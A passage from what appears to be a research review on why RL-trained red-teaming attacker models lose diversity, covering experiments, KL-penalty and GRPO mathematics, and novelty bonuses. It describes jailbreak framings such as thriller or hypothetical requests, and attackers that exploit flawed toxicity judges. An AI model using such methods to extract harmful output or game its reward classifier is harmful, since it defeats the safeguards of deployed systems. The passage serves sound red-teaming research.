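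A smaller experiment suggests that higher success need not reduce variety. Perez and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher and, without further training, gave it a few earlier questions as examples, strongly favoring ones that had drawn offensive replies. Its questions drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, close to the rate for the RL attacker with the strongest penalty, and its self-BLEU was 33.7, compared with 32.5 without examples. The comparison with the RL attacker is imperfect because the models differ in size, and 36% of the smaller model's questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% of the RL attacker's.

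### Removing the diversity reward in 2023

Casper and colleagues directly tested what happens when an attacker has no incentive to vary its prompts. They trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, with PPO, using a reward that combined a classifier's score for the target's output with a bonus for prompts that were far apart in the target's embeddings. They then repeated the training without the bonus.

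The experiment on false claims targeted GPT-3-text-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter model. Without the bonus, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were the same garbled string of politicians' names. This is the plainest recorded case of collapse, because detecting it requires no embedding or similarity threshold. The published examples also include near-variants of that string, so the true rate of repetition was probably higher.

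The experiment on toxic text targeted the smaller GPT-2-xl. With the bonus, an average of 31% of completions were toxic, compared with under 1% when the target wrote unprompted. Without the bonus, the attacker wrote prompts made almost entirely of two common words, and none of the completions were toxic, so collapse does not always leave a developer with even one useful attack. A separate classifier from those used for the reward produced the 0% figure, so the attacker may have found a prompt that satisfied only the reward classifiers, or training may have failed.

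Casper and colleagues still saw some collapse with the bonus. In the false-claims experiment, five randomly chosen successful prompts from one run all open with "Republicans", and five from the other run all open with "Obama". They did not report a diversity score with or without the bonus, so the ablation shows a severe collapse but does not measure how much of it the bonus prevented.

### Three co-training runs in 2026

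Tava tried to reproduce a loss of diversity that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported when they alternated between updating the attacker and the target. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the target was Phi-4-mini-instruct, both openly available models. In each round, Tava gave the attacker two GRPO updates, then fine-tuned the target on successful attacks paired with refusals. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 goals, and each attack earned a reward of 1 if the judge counted it as successful and 0 otherwise. The attacker's instructions did not mention strategies, so it was free to choose its own.

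Tava measured success against the original target to separate the attacker's progress from changes in the target's defences. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is the share of its initial spread that the attacker keeps among attacks on the same goal. Tava's criterion for reduced diversity, set before training, required ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval to fall below 0.75 and first-attempt success to rise by at least ten percentage points.

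| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 8 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after 4 rounds | 42% | 4% | 35% |
| First-attempt success after 8 rounds | 92% | 38% | 58% |
| First-attempt success after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

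All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. In two runs, the attacker's spread grew to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before shrinking. Run 1 reached 42% success before losing any spread, and in Run 3 success rose from 35% to 58% between rounds 4 and 8 while ADR stayed at 0.79. Over all of training, ADR fell as success rose, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. Both also changed steadily with time, so the correlations do not show that one caused the other.

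The kinds of successful attack also changed. Across the three runs, hypothetical framing rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while requests to put the content in another form, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%. One dominant strategy replaced another, so the overall narrowing in strategy was modest. The normalised entropy of the pooled successes, calculated from Tava's shares, fell from about 0.65 to about 0.54. By the last update, hypothetical framing was far ahead of every other strategy in Runs 1 and 2, while the successes in Run 3 were spread over several strategies. These successes were against the updated target, which had been training on the attacker's earlier attacks. Requests for another format may have declined partly because the target had learned to refuse them, in which case their decline would not count as collapse.

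The narrowing within goals is better supported. At the last checkpoint, attacks were less varied than before training for 22, 24 and 24 of the 25 goals that Tava could compare in the three runs. After Tava matched attacks by length, however, the upper ends of the final confidence intervals were 0.84, 0.751 and 0.80, so none of the runs would have met the 0.75 criterion.

Tava, the study's only author, ran every diversity check on the same 26 development goals and never scored the held-out test goals, so agreement between the three runs is weak evidence about other goals. Tava ended training early, for budget reasons, after seeing that the intervals had fallen below 0.75 in every run, which may make the result look stronger than it is. The final checks used newly drawn attacks, but 47% to 74% of their texts also appeared in the preceding checkpoint's sample. The study had no comparison run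 with a fixed target, so it cannot show whether co-training causes more narrowing than RL alone.

### The same loss in ordinary chatbots

Developers saw a similar loss of variety when they used RL to make chatbots more helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model with scores that predict human preferences. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) describes a trade-off between handling new inputs well and producing varied outputs. Kirk and colleagues found less variety among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. For an attacker, these correspond to variety within a goal and across goals.

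Some of this narrowing is desirable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes. It should always answer "probably" rather than answer yes 90% of the time and no 10% of the time.

Later work found that the training data matters as well as the algorithm. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They measured the spread of embeddings among 16 answers to each prompt. One series of models lost 62% of the base model's spread when fine-tuned on worked examples from only two other models, and regained 4 percentage points in a later RL stage. A second series, fine-tuned on examples from more sources, lost 38% at that stage,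 another 23 points when trained on preferred and rejected answers, and 5 more in RL. Models trained with RL directly from the base model kept 93% of its spread.

The last figure is weak evidence that RL does little harm to diversity, because the models' answers are less likely to lose variety when training changes their performance very little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models trained only with RL answered 49% to 61% of questions correctly at the first try, against 56% for the base model. In the second series, RL removed 37% of the base model's spread on the same problems, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct method.

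Karouzos and colleagues also separated the variety lost because a model stopped giving wrong answers from the variety lost among correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming tasks. Similarly, for an attacker, only the variety lost among successful attacks counts towards collapse.

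## Why rewarding success narrows the attacks

An attacker rewarded only for success would narrow its range of attacks even if training worked perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make this argument for language models in general. But real training seldom reaches the theoretical optimum, and attackers can also narrow during training in ways that the optimum does not require.

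### The highest reward goes to a single attack

The expected reward is the average reward of all possible prompts, weighted by the probability that the attacker generates each one. This average cannot exceed the highest reward, so the attacker maximizes it by always generating the prompt with that reward.

Suppose an attacker can frame a request as a thriller, a training course or a translation exercise, and these framings earn average rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. An attacker that uses all three equally often earns an average of 0.67. Dropping the translation exercise raises this to 0.95, and dropping the training course as well raises it to 1.0. That last step gains only 0.05, but the developer loses an attack that works nearly as well as the best one.

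While the attacker uses all three framings equally, the training course scores 0.23 above the average, so GRPO makes it more likely. Once the attacker stops using the translation, the training course scores 0.05 below the average, so GRPO makes it less likely. GRPO magnifies this small difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the group. In a group of eight thrillers and eight training courses, the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same in a group where half the attacks succeed and half fail outright.

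Korbak and colleagues distinguish this problem from poor exploration and a faulty judge. Even if the developer sampled every possible prompt equally often and the judge scored each one perfectly, an attacker that wrote only the best prompt would still earn the highest expected reward.

The argument is weaker when several attacks tie for the highest reward. An attacker that maximises reward uses only the tied attacks, but any split among them earns the same reward. Ties are common in red teaming because many developers give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the thriller and the training course both succeed every time, maximising reward doesn't require the attacker to drop either, so something else must be the cause if it does.

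### What a KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty changes the optimum. Averaged over all prompts, the penalised reward that the attacker now maximises is

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x)).

Korbak and colleagues show that the best attacker under this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x) / β) over all prompts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof needs only algebra. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

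r(x) = β log(π*(x) / π₀(x)) + β log Z.

Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β log Z − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π*(x)).

β log Z does not depend on the attacker. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of the attacker from π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this result as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior belief, the reward as the evidence, and π* as the updated belief.

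If the starting model uses the three framings equally often, the optimum depends on β as follows.

| β | Thriller (reward 1.0) | Training course (0.9) | Translation (0.1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.01, the training course appears about once in 22,000 attacks. The shift in odds between two attacks depends on the gap between their rewards divided by β. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better attack by 1.1 at β = 1, by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.01.

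This sensitivity may explain why modest changes to the penalty had such large effects in the 2022 experiments. Perez and colleagues' KL weights of 0.4 and 0.3 correspond to β of about 0.67 and 0.43. If the judge rates the reply to one question 99% likely to be offensive and the reply to another 50% likely, then at the optimum the reward multiplies the odds of the attacker asking the first question rather than the second by about 350 at the higher weight and about 9,200 at the lower. Their attackers may not have reached the optimum, so these figures indicate only the direction and rough scale of the effect.

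The penalty can preserve only the variety that the starting model had, and it also preserves that model's preference for attacks that earn little reward. Suppose the starting model writes translations 98% of the time, and thrillers and training courses 1% of the time each. At β = 1, the best attacker still writes translations 95% of the time, although they earn almost no reward. At β = 0.1, it writes them less than 1% of the time, but thrillers outnumber training courses by almost three to one.

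The penalty also does little to discourage complete collapse. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the best attacker scores 0.92 on the penalised objective, and an attacker that writes only thrillers scores 0.89. GRPO weakens the penalty further, because dividing the rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it. In the group of thrillers and training courses, a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.005.

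When rewards are only 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every successful attack by the same factor. An attacker at this optimum would therefore lose its failures but keep its successful attacks in the same proportions as the starting model. Tava's attackers, which trained on such rewards, do not seem to have reached this optimum. Hypothetical framing came to account for 63% of their successes but had accounted for none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes, although 20 is a small sample and the targets had changed in the meantime.

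### How training narrows before it reaches an optimum

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from training a model to match it. Policy gradient training can fail at the second step by favouring outputs the model already produces often.

An attacker might write thrillers 20% of the time and training courses 10% of the time, both of which always succeed, and spend the other 70% on attacks that always fail. In the simplest model of an attacker, each framing has a score that determines its probability, and the policy gradient changes that score in proportion to the framing's probability times its advantage. The two successful framings have equal advantages, but thrillers are twice as common, so their score initially rises twice as fast. If training follows these average updates until only 7% of attacks fail, the attacker writes thrillers 80% of the time and training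 courses 13% of the time. The ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 6:1, although neither framing works better than the other. The KL-penalised optimum would have kept it at 2:1.

Rewarding a language model for one thriller also changes the probability of many related texts, because the model does not have a separate score for each framing. The calculation shows that an attack can disappear even if it succeeds as often as the others, but it cannot predict how fast a real attacker will narrow.

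Chance adds to this effect because training uses samples instead of averages. If k attacks in a group of G succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of √((G − k) / k). In a group of 16, a lone winner gets +3.87, while four winners get +1.73 each. The lone winner may be lucky, since another strategy might have succeeded had the attacker written it. The attacker then writes more attacks like the winner, which can win again in the next round. An attack that never appears in a group gets no reward, and one that the attacker writes once in a thousand attempts appears in fewer than 2% of groups of 16.

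Lone winners matter most early in training, when most attacks fail. In Tava's three earlier runs, groups with a single winner supplied 45% to 66% of positive advantage over the first three updates, but only 2% to 8% over the last three. The attackers kept narrowing their attacks as this share fell, so lone winners cannot be the whole explanation, though their early influence may have lasted.

### Six possible causes in one training loop

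Tava's follow-up study examines six points in the training loop where narrowing might begin. It compares the results expected if narrowing began at each point with records of every attack, score and update.

| Possible cause | Expected if it were the main cause | What Tava found |
|---|---|---|
| Target adaptation: the target learns to refuse earlier attacks | Less narrowing against a fixed target | The attacker narrowed sooner against a fixed target |
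| Success edge: some attacks work better than others, whatever the training | Attacks like earlier winners succeed more often, even against a fixed target | They did in every run, for unknown reasons |
| Reward reinforcement: training makes winners more likely | Winners vary less than attacks as a whole | They did, but the effect on their probability is unmeasured |
| Row cap: each update uses at most 512 attacks | The selected attacks are unusually uniform | They were about as varied as the rest |
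| Update size: a few huge updates push the attacker into a corner | Smaller updates prevent narrowing | Smaller updates delayed and reduced it |
| Measurement: ADR falls because attacks get longer | ADR stays near 1 after adjustment for length | It ended between 0.57 and 0.84 |

Using the same models and reward as in the earlier runs, Tava trained three attackers for 24 updates each, from the same starting model and random seed. The co-trained arm alternated attacker and target updates as before. The frozen-target arm never updated the target. The third arm kept the target updates but halved the attacker's learning rate. The success rates below are again measured against the original target.

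| | Co-trained | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| 95% interval after 24 updates | 0.493–0.610 | 0.465–0.578 | 0.631–0.782 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

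The frozen-target arm provides the comparison that the earlier study lacked. Its attacker had lost half its spread by update 12, while the co-trained attacker had lost only a tenth. By update 24 the two were nearly level. Updating the target therefore seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six updates without preventing it. Tava updated the target only lightly, with about 12 optimiser steps each time, and a stronger or more frequent defence might have a different effect.

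The half-rate attacker appears to have kept the most diversity at update 12, but it had also learned the least. Tava therefore compared the attackers at similar success rates. Where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, mean ADR was 0.93 for the co-trained attacker, 0.75 for the half-rate attacker and 0.68 for the attacker with the frozen target. Each mean covers only one to four checkpoints. The lower learning rate seems mainly to have delayed the loss of diversity, although the half-rate attacker's ADR had levelled off at around 0.70 over the last four updates.

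### Winners and their neighbours

Rewarding success can narrow an attacker's output only if its successful attacks are less varied than its attacks as a whole. Tava found that in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks on a goal lay closer together on average than all valid attacks on the same goals. These 72 comparisons are far from independent because they come from only three attackers, each measured repeatedly as it changed. They show that the reward favours a narrower set of attacks than the attacker writes, but not that the updates move the attacker towards that set.

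New attacks also did better when they resembled earlier successful ones. For each attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous update. Over updates 2 to 12, new attacks succeeded more often if that neighbour had succeeded, by 13.3 percentage points in the co-trained arm, 13.5 in the frozen-target arm and 13.8 in the half-rate arm. If target updates were driving the narrowing, this advantage should shrink just after a target update, because the target would have learned to refuse the earlier successful attacks. In the co-trained arm, the advantage was 14.1 points just after a target update and 12.7 points otherwise, a difference well within the margin of error.

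The four-word opening that came to dominate the co-trained attacker's training attacks had a similar advantage. It was still rare during updates 7 to 11, when the most common opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks. Over updates 19 to 24, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, compared with 60% and 47% against the frozen target. The attackers had therefore largely stopped using attacks that still worked about half the time, as mode collapse requires, though some of those attacks may have used the same strategy under a different opening.

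The advantages shifted as the example of the thriller and the training course predicts. Over updates 9 to 14, the co-trained attacker's attacks with the common opening had a mean advantage between +0.07 and +0.28. From update 17, their mean advantage was close to zero because these attacks had become the average. Over updates 17 to 21, the mean advantage of the other attacks was between −0.12 and −0.18.

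Tava concludes that the narrowing probably arises between the judge's score and the attacker's next batch, because some attacks succeed more often and a reward for success alone makes them more common. The evidence that the reward has this effect is thin. Tava did not record the probability of fixed attacks before and after an update, so the effect of reinforcement on it cannot be checked directly. An indirect check gave mixed results. If reinforcement works as proposed, strategies that are over-represented among winning attacks should gain share in the next batch. The rank correlation between over-representation and gain in share was only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in the three earlier runs, but 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30 in the three new arms.

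### What one seed per arm cannot show

Each arm is a single run, so chance could account for some of the differences between them. Tava calculated the 95% intervals by resampling the development goals, so they reflect how much the result depends on the choice of goals, not how much a second run would differ.

Runs with identical settings can differ a lot early on. The co-trained and frozen-target arms had the same settings until the first target update, which came after the second attacker update, but their ADRs already differed by 0.16 by then. At the frozen-target arm's second update, the attacker's average estimated distance from the starting model reached 2,562, compared with less than 3 at nearly every other update in the study. This unusually large update may have sped up the narrowing at first, but the attacker kept narrowing for ten more updates of ordinary size.

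At update 12, the four available runs with a changing target had ADRs of 0.70, 0.70, 0.76 and 0.89. The frozen-target figure of 0.50 is three standard deviations below their mean, so the early gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The final gap of 0.03 between the co-trained and frozen-target arms is no larger than the usual variation between runs at that stage. The half-rate attacker's lead of 0.15 over the co-trained one is clearly larger than that variation, but with only one run it is unclear whether the lead would last.

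One run is enough, however, to refute the claim that an attacker narrows only when its target changes. Perez and colleagues' attackers also narrowed against a fixed chatbot in 2022, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on thrillers and crime novels against GPT-4.1, which they did not update.

The reason for the higher success rate is also unclear. One classifier produced every score, and Tava had no person or second judge check them. The favoured attacks may exploit a weakness in the target, or the classifier may simply be prone to scoring them as successes. All three arms also used the same reward, so the study did not directly test the reward, the main suspected cause of the lost diversity. Tava suggests adding a reward for differences between attacks. If ADR then rose while success held steady, that would show that changing the reward can prevent the loss.

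### Entropy loss in reasoning models

Developers who train models to reason with RL, usually on mathematics problems with checkable answers, have met a similar decline in token entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that it drops sharply early in training and that performance levels off as it runs out. Their fitted rule is

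R = −a × exp(H) + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. Performance can therefore rise no further than b − a, which it reaches when entropy is zero. In experiments on 11 open models without a KL penalty, Cui and colleagues found that entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, while the models made 76% of their eventual gains.

They also derived what drives the decline. If an update changes the score of each option by Δ, then to a first approximation

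change in entropy = −Cov(log π, Δ),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the already likely options gain the most. Since Δ follows the advantage, rewarding a common choice lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it, as verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to using the method in the training library verl, explains. An attacker that raises the share of one framing from 5% to 10% becomes more varied, but one that raises it from 60% to 80% becomes less so.

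This may explain why some attackers produced more varied attacks before their range narrowed. Tava's co-trained attacker reached an ADR of 1.14 after seven updates, and the ADR of two of the three earlier attackers also rose well above 1. The untrained attackers rarely succeeded, so their first rewards probably went to unusual attacks. By contrast, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was mostly positive throughout, which made entropy fall steadily. Tava cites the covariance result as support for the proposed mechanism but does not test it on attackers.

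Some causes of entropy loss lie outside the reward. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces part of the loss to clipping in PPO and GRPO, where the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it. With ε = 0.2, the upper limit removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 past 0.012, or from 0.5 past 0.6. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes raising the upper limit as a remedy, so that rare but successful tokens can gain more probability. Tava used the same clipping limits in every arm, so clipping is another possible cause that the study did not isolate.

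Researchers disagree about how much entropy loss matters for reasoning. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reviews work arguing that it harms the final model, because similar outputs earn similar rewards and leave little to learn from. Tava's attackers had not reached that stage, since the share of groups with both successes and failures, the only groups GRPO can learn from, rose from 39% to 89% during training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that one method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet models of 3 and 7 billion parameters trained with it still answered 61% and 71% of a set of mathematics problems correctly. Preserving more entropy did not consistently improve accuracy.

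Unlike an attacker, a reasoning model can lose variety and still do its job if it keeps one reliable route to the right answer. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) leaves out the KL penalty, citing work that found it had a negligible or harmful effect on reasoning, whereas in red teaming the penalty was the original defence against collapse.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a method from the reasoning literature on their attacker. The method kept token entropy from falling, but the attacker still framed nearly every request as a thriller or crime novel. They attribute this to the reward, which favours whichever framing reliably works and doesn't encourage the attacker to try others.

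## Novelty bonuses over words and embeddings

A developer can reduce the reward for an attack each time the attacker repeats it. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, applied this idea to red teaming in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. They took it from curiosity-driven exploration, in which researchers give a robot or a game-playing program extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that it keeps exploring even when the task rarely gives a reward.

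Hong and colleagues attribute low attack diversity to two causes: reward maximisation pulls the attacker towards a single text, and the attacker has no incentive to try new attacks. Without that incentive, even an attacker whose output stays random can cycle through a few attacks that already worked. Hong and colleagues add an entropy bonus to counter the pull towards one text and novelty bonuses to reward new attacks.

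### The full reward

For a prompt x and the target's answer y, the reward is

R(y) − G(x) − β log(π(x) / π₀(x)) − λ₁ log π(x) − λ₂ × overlap(x) − λ₃ × similarity(x).

R is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is toxic. G is a second classifier's estimate of the probability that the prompt is gibberish. The third term is the KL penalty, with a very small β of 0.001. The fourth is the entropy bonus, with a λ₁ of 0.01. This bonus is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write.

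The last two terms lower the reward for prompts that resemble earlier ones. Overlap is the prompt's self-BLEU against earlier prompts, averaged over several n-gram lengths, and similarity is the average cosine similarity between its embedding and theirs. Both terms have a weight of 1. Hong and colleagues' printed formula for similarity sums the cosines instead of averaging them. They probably used the average, though, because a sum would grow with the number of earlier prompts, and they describe the bonus as lying between 0 and 1.

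The earlier prompts are all those the attacker has written since training began, successful or not. This history reached 100,000 prompts in one experiment. Casper and colleagues' bonus compares texts only within the current batch, so an attacker can return to an old attack without reducing its bonus. A history can also cover a single episode, so that each attempt earns a bonus for differing from earlier attempts in that episode.

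### One attack's reward by hand

Suppose an attacker writes 20-token prompts, and the starting model gives each token of one prompt a probability of 8%. Early in training, the attacker gives each of those tokens 50%. The answer is 95% likely to be toxic, the overlap is 0.30 and the similarity is 0.25. ln π(x) is 20 × ln 0.5 = −13.9, so the entropy bonus is 0.14. ln π₀(x) is −50.5, so the KL penalty is 0.001 × 36.7, or about 0.04.

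The table compares this prompt with the same prompt after the attacker has written it thousands of times and gives each token a 98% probability. The last column shows a new prompt that works less well and that the attacker is no more likely to write than the starting model was.

| Term | Early | After many repeats | New, weaker prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | +0.95 | +0.95 | +0.60 |
| Gibberish | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
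| KL penalty | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Entropy bonus | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.51 |
| Overlap of words | −0.30 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Similarity of embeddings | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.45 | −0.75 | 0.81 |

The first three terms alone would give 0.86, 0.85 and 0.55, so the attacker would have no reason to abandon the prompt it already repeats. With the bonuses, the new prompt has the highest reward. It would still receive 0.21 if its answer were not toxic at all, far more than the repeated successful prompt receives. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a developer must tune the weights to keep novelty from dominating, and that the right weights can depend on the model and the task.

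### What the bonuses achieved

Hong and colleagues used PPO to train the attacker, GPT-2, which has only 137 million parameters. In one experiment, the attacker read the first four words of a film review and added up to ten tokens, and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews continued the text. In another, the attacker read three instructions and wrote a fourth, of at most 20 tokens, for a target trained to follow instructions. Hong and colleagues compared this attacker with ones trained using only the KL penalty or Casper and colleagues' bonus, with three random seeds for each method.

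In the film review task, the curiosity attacker elicited toxic text about as often as the other RL attackers, and its prompts were more varied in both wording and embeddings. In the instruction task, it also succeeded more often, against both a version of GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7B. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective prompts are harder to find in this task, so exploration helps more.

The differences were largest on two further targets, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, for which each method wrote 120,000 prompts. The curiosity attacker produced around 50,000 different prompts whose answers scored above 0.9 for toxicity, and the baselines produced around 500. Four runs of plain RL against GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct produced 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts. Two runs found attacks that worked and repeated them, while the other two wrote varied prompts that seldom worked. Prompts count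 as different unless they are identical, so the 50,000 could include many paraphrases.

All of these scores are calculated over every prompt written during training. An attacker could repeat one attack for a thousand updates, switch to another when the bonus for the first ran out, and still score as varied overall. This does not matter to a developer who only wants a collection of attacks, and Zhao and colleagues argue that the data is the main product of red teaming. But the scores are a poor guide to how varied the attacks would be if the developer kept sampling from the finished attacker.

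Hong and colleagues also attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback to avoid toxic answers. They found 196 prompts whose answers the classifier marked as toxic. Sixteen people who tried for five minutes each found none whose answers it rated above 50% likely to be toxic. The printed examples weaken this result. One prompt asked how to find out whether a cat was a good friend, and the target politely replied that cats are not sentient and cannot be friends with humans. The classifier rated that reply 99% likely to be toxic. Most of the other examples are similar, so the attacker had at least partly learned to exploit the classifier.

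The judge in the Dolly experiment, a different classifier, was also unreliable. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 label 3,000 answers per method and reported that it agreed with 71% of the classifier's toxic labels, but their published breakdown implies about 53%.

### Why entropy alone was not enough

In the film-review task, Hong and colleagues also tested simpler remedies. Raising the KL weight made the prompts more varied but less successful, and no weight matched the curiosity attacker on both variety and success. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, also increased variety, but plain RL at a temperature of 2.0 still produced less varied prompts than the curiosity attacker at 0.7.

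They then added the bonuses one at a time. The entropy bonus slightly raised success and the spread of embeddings but did not reduce word overlap. The word-overlap bonus increased the variety of both words and embeddings, and all three bonuses together produced the most variety. An entropy weight of 1 considerably reduced success, whereas smaller weights made little difference.

The mathematics of the KL penalty suggests why the entropy bonus does so little. If an attack's other rewards r(x) stay fixed, the best attacker under both terms is

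π*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^(β / (β + λ₁)) × exp(r(x) / (β + λ₁)),

where ∝ means "proportional to". With β = 0.001 and λ₁ = 0.01, the exponent on π₀ is 1/11. The attacker therefore keeps almost none of the starting model's preferences, and a prompt that the starting model writes 1,000 times as often as another keeps a lead of less than two to one. The reward still dominates, however, because a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 8,900. The bonus spreads the attacker's output only among prompts with nearly equal rewards. Novelty bonuses work differently, because the reward of each prompt falls as the attacker repeats it and the best choice keeps changing.

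### Why the embedding bonus stagnates

Zhao and colleagues found a flaw in averaging similarity over the whole history: each new prompt changes the average less as the history grows. Suppose the attacker finds a prompt whose average similarity to the N earlier prompts is 0.2, and repeats it until its average similarity is 0.6. Each copy has a similarity of 1 to the prompt, so after k copies the average is

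(0.2 × N + k) / (N + k).

This equals 0.6 when k = N, so to reach that average the attacker must write as many copies as there were earlier prompts. That takes 100 copies after 100 prompts and 100,000 copies after 100,000 prompts. In the second case, a thousand copies would raise the average only from 0.200 to 0.208. Late in training, the attacker can therefore repeat an unusual prompt many times and keep almost all of its embedding bonus.

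Averaging also encourages the attacker to explore in one direction. If every embedding has length 1, the average similarity equals the dot product of the new embedding and the mean of all the earlier ones. The largest bonus therefore goes to prompts whose embeddings point away from that mean, even if the attacker has already written many like them. Zhao and colleagues plotted the embeddings of successive prompts and found that curiosity attackers moved mainly in one direction.

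Their fix is to average the similarity over only the 16 most similar earlier prompts. Sixteen earlier copies of a prompt are then enough to raise its similarity to 1, however many prompts the history holds. The word-overlap bonus does not need this fix, because BLEU counts an n-gram as matched if any earlier prompt contains it, so a single earlier copy produces complete overlap.

Zhao and colleagues' full method also stops rewarding toxicity above a set level, so the clearest test of the nearest-neighbour change alone is the version that adds it to the curiosity method.

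| | Whole history | 16 nearest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on toxicity | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Attack success rate | 44% | 48% |
| Self-BLEU diversity | 0.829 | 0.834 |
| Vendi score, words | 0.767 | 0.848 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.355 | 0.387 |
| Vendi score, embeddings | 0.083 | 0.102 |

In every diversity row, a higher score means more variety. The nearest-neighbour version scored higher on all four, but each method had only three runs, and no gap is much larger than the standard error of the whole-history result. The toxicity weights differ because Zhao and colleagues compared attackers with similar success rates. When both versions used a weight of 0.4, the whole-history version succeeded 69% of the time, about 21 percentage points more often than the nearest-neighbour version.

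They also varied the number of neighbours within their full method. Averaging over the whole history produced the highest mean embedding distance, 0.411 against 0.391 for 16 neighbours, which is unsurprising because it rewards almost exactly that quantity. But its word-based scores and its Vendi score for embeddings were lower. Using only the nearest prompt gave results close to those for 16 neighbours, apart from a lower Vendi score for words.

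### New wording for an old strategy

Even a bonus that never stagnates can be earned by rewording an attack that already works, which may be the easiest way to produce different text. Switching to a new strategy risks losing the success reward and may add little extra novelty. In Tava's measurements, untrained attacks on different goals were only about 0.02 further apart than attacks on the same goal. With a weight of 1, a bonus based on those distances would add about 0.02 to the reward for switching to a completely different harm, while one failed attack can lower the reward by nearly 1.

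Hong and colleagues noticed that their attacker sometimes exploited Dolly by leaving sentences unfinished, because Dolly tended to continue the text rather than treat it as an instruction. An attacker can leave a sentence about any subject unfinished, so it can keep earning novelty bonuses by exploiting the same weakness. After the study appeared, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, reported that the researchers next wanted the attacker to write prompts about a wider variety of topics.

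Zhao and colleagues print ten prompts from a curiosity attacker, which show a similar pattern. Eight are yes-or-no questions beginning with "Are" or "Were", and most of these ask whether some group of people has a vice. Several contain invented hyphenated compounds, an easy way to create n-grams that no earlier prompt contains. Zhao and colleagues chose these examples to show the advantages of their own attacker, so the prompts may not be typical.

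The bonuses prevented the most extreme repetition. In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, plain RL scored 0.037 on self-BLEU diversity and the curiosity attacker scored 0.570, at almost the same success rate. But later work on reward-proportional sampling found that RL attackers with diversity bonuses often still wrote a small set of similar prompts, or wrote varied prompts that failed.

### Entropy bonuses on longer attacks

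Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two ways of preserving token entropy on a much larger attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, which could write up to 512 tokens. They first added an entropy bonus that applied only while average token entropy was below 2.0. It covered just the first five tokens, because they reasoned that the opening determines the strategy. The weight on the bonus depended on the average reward r̄ of the current batch:

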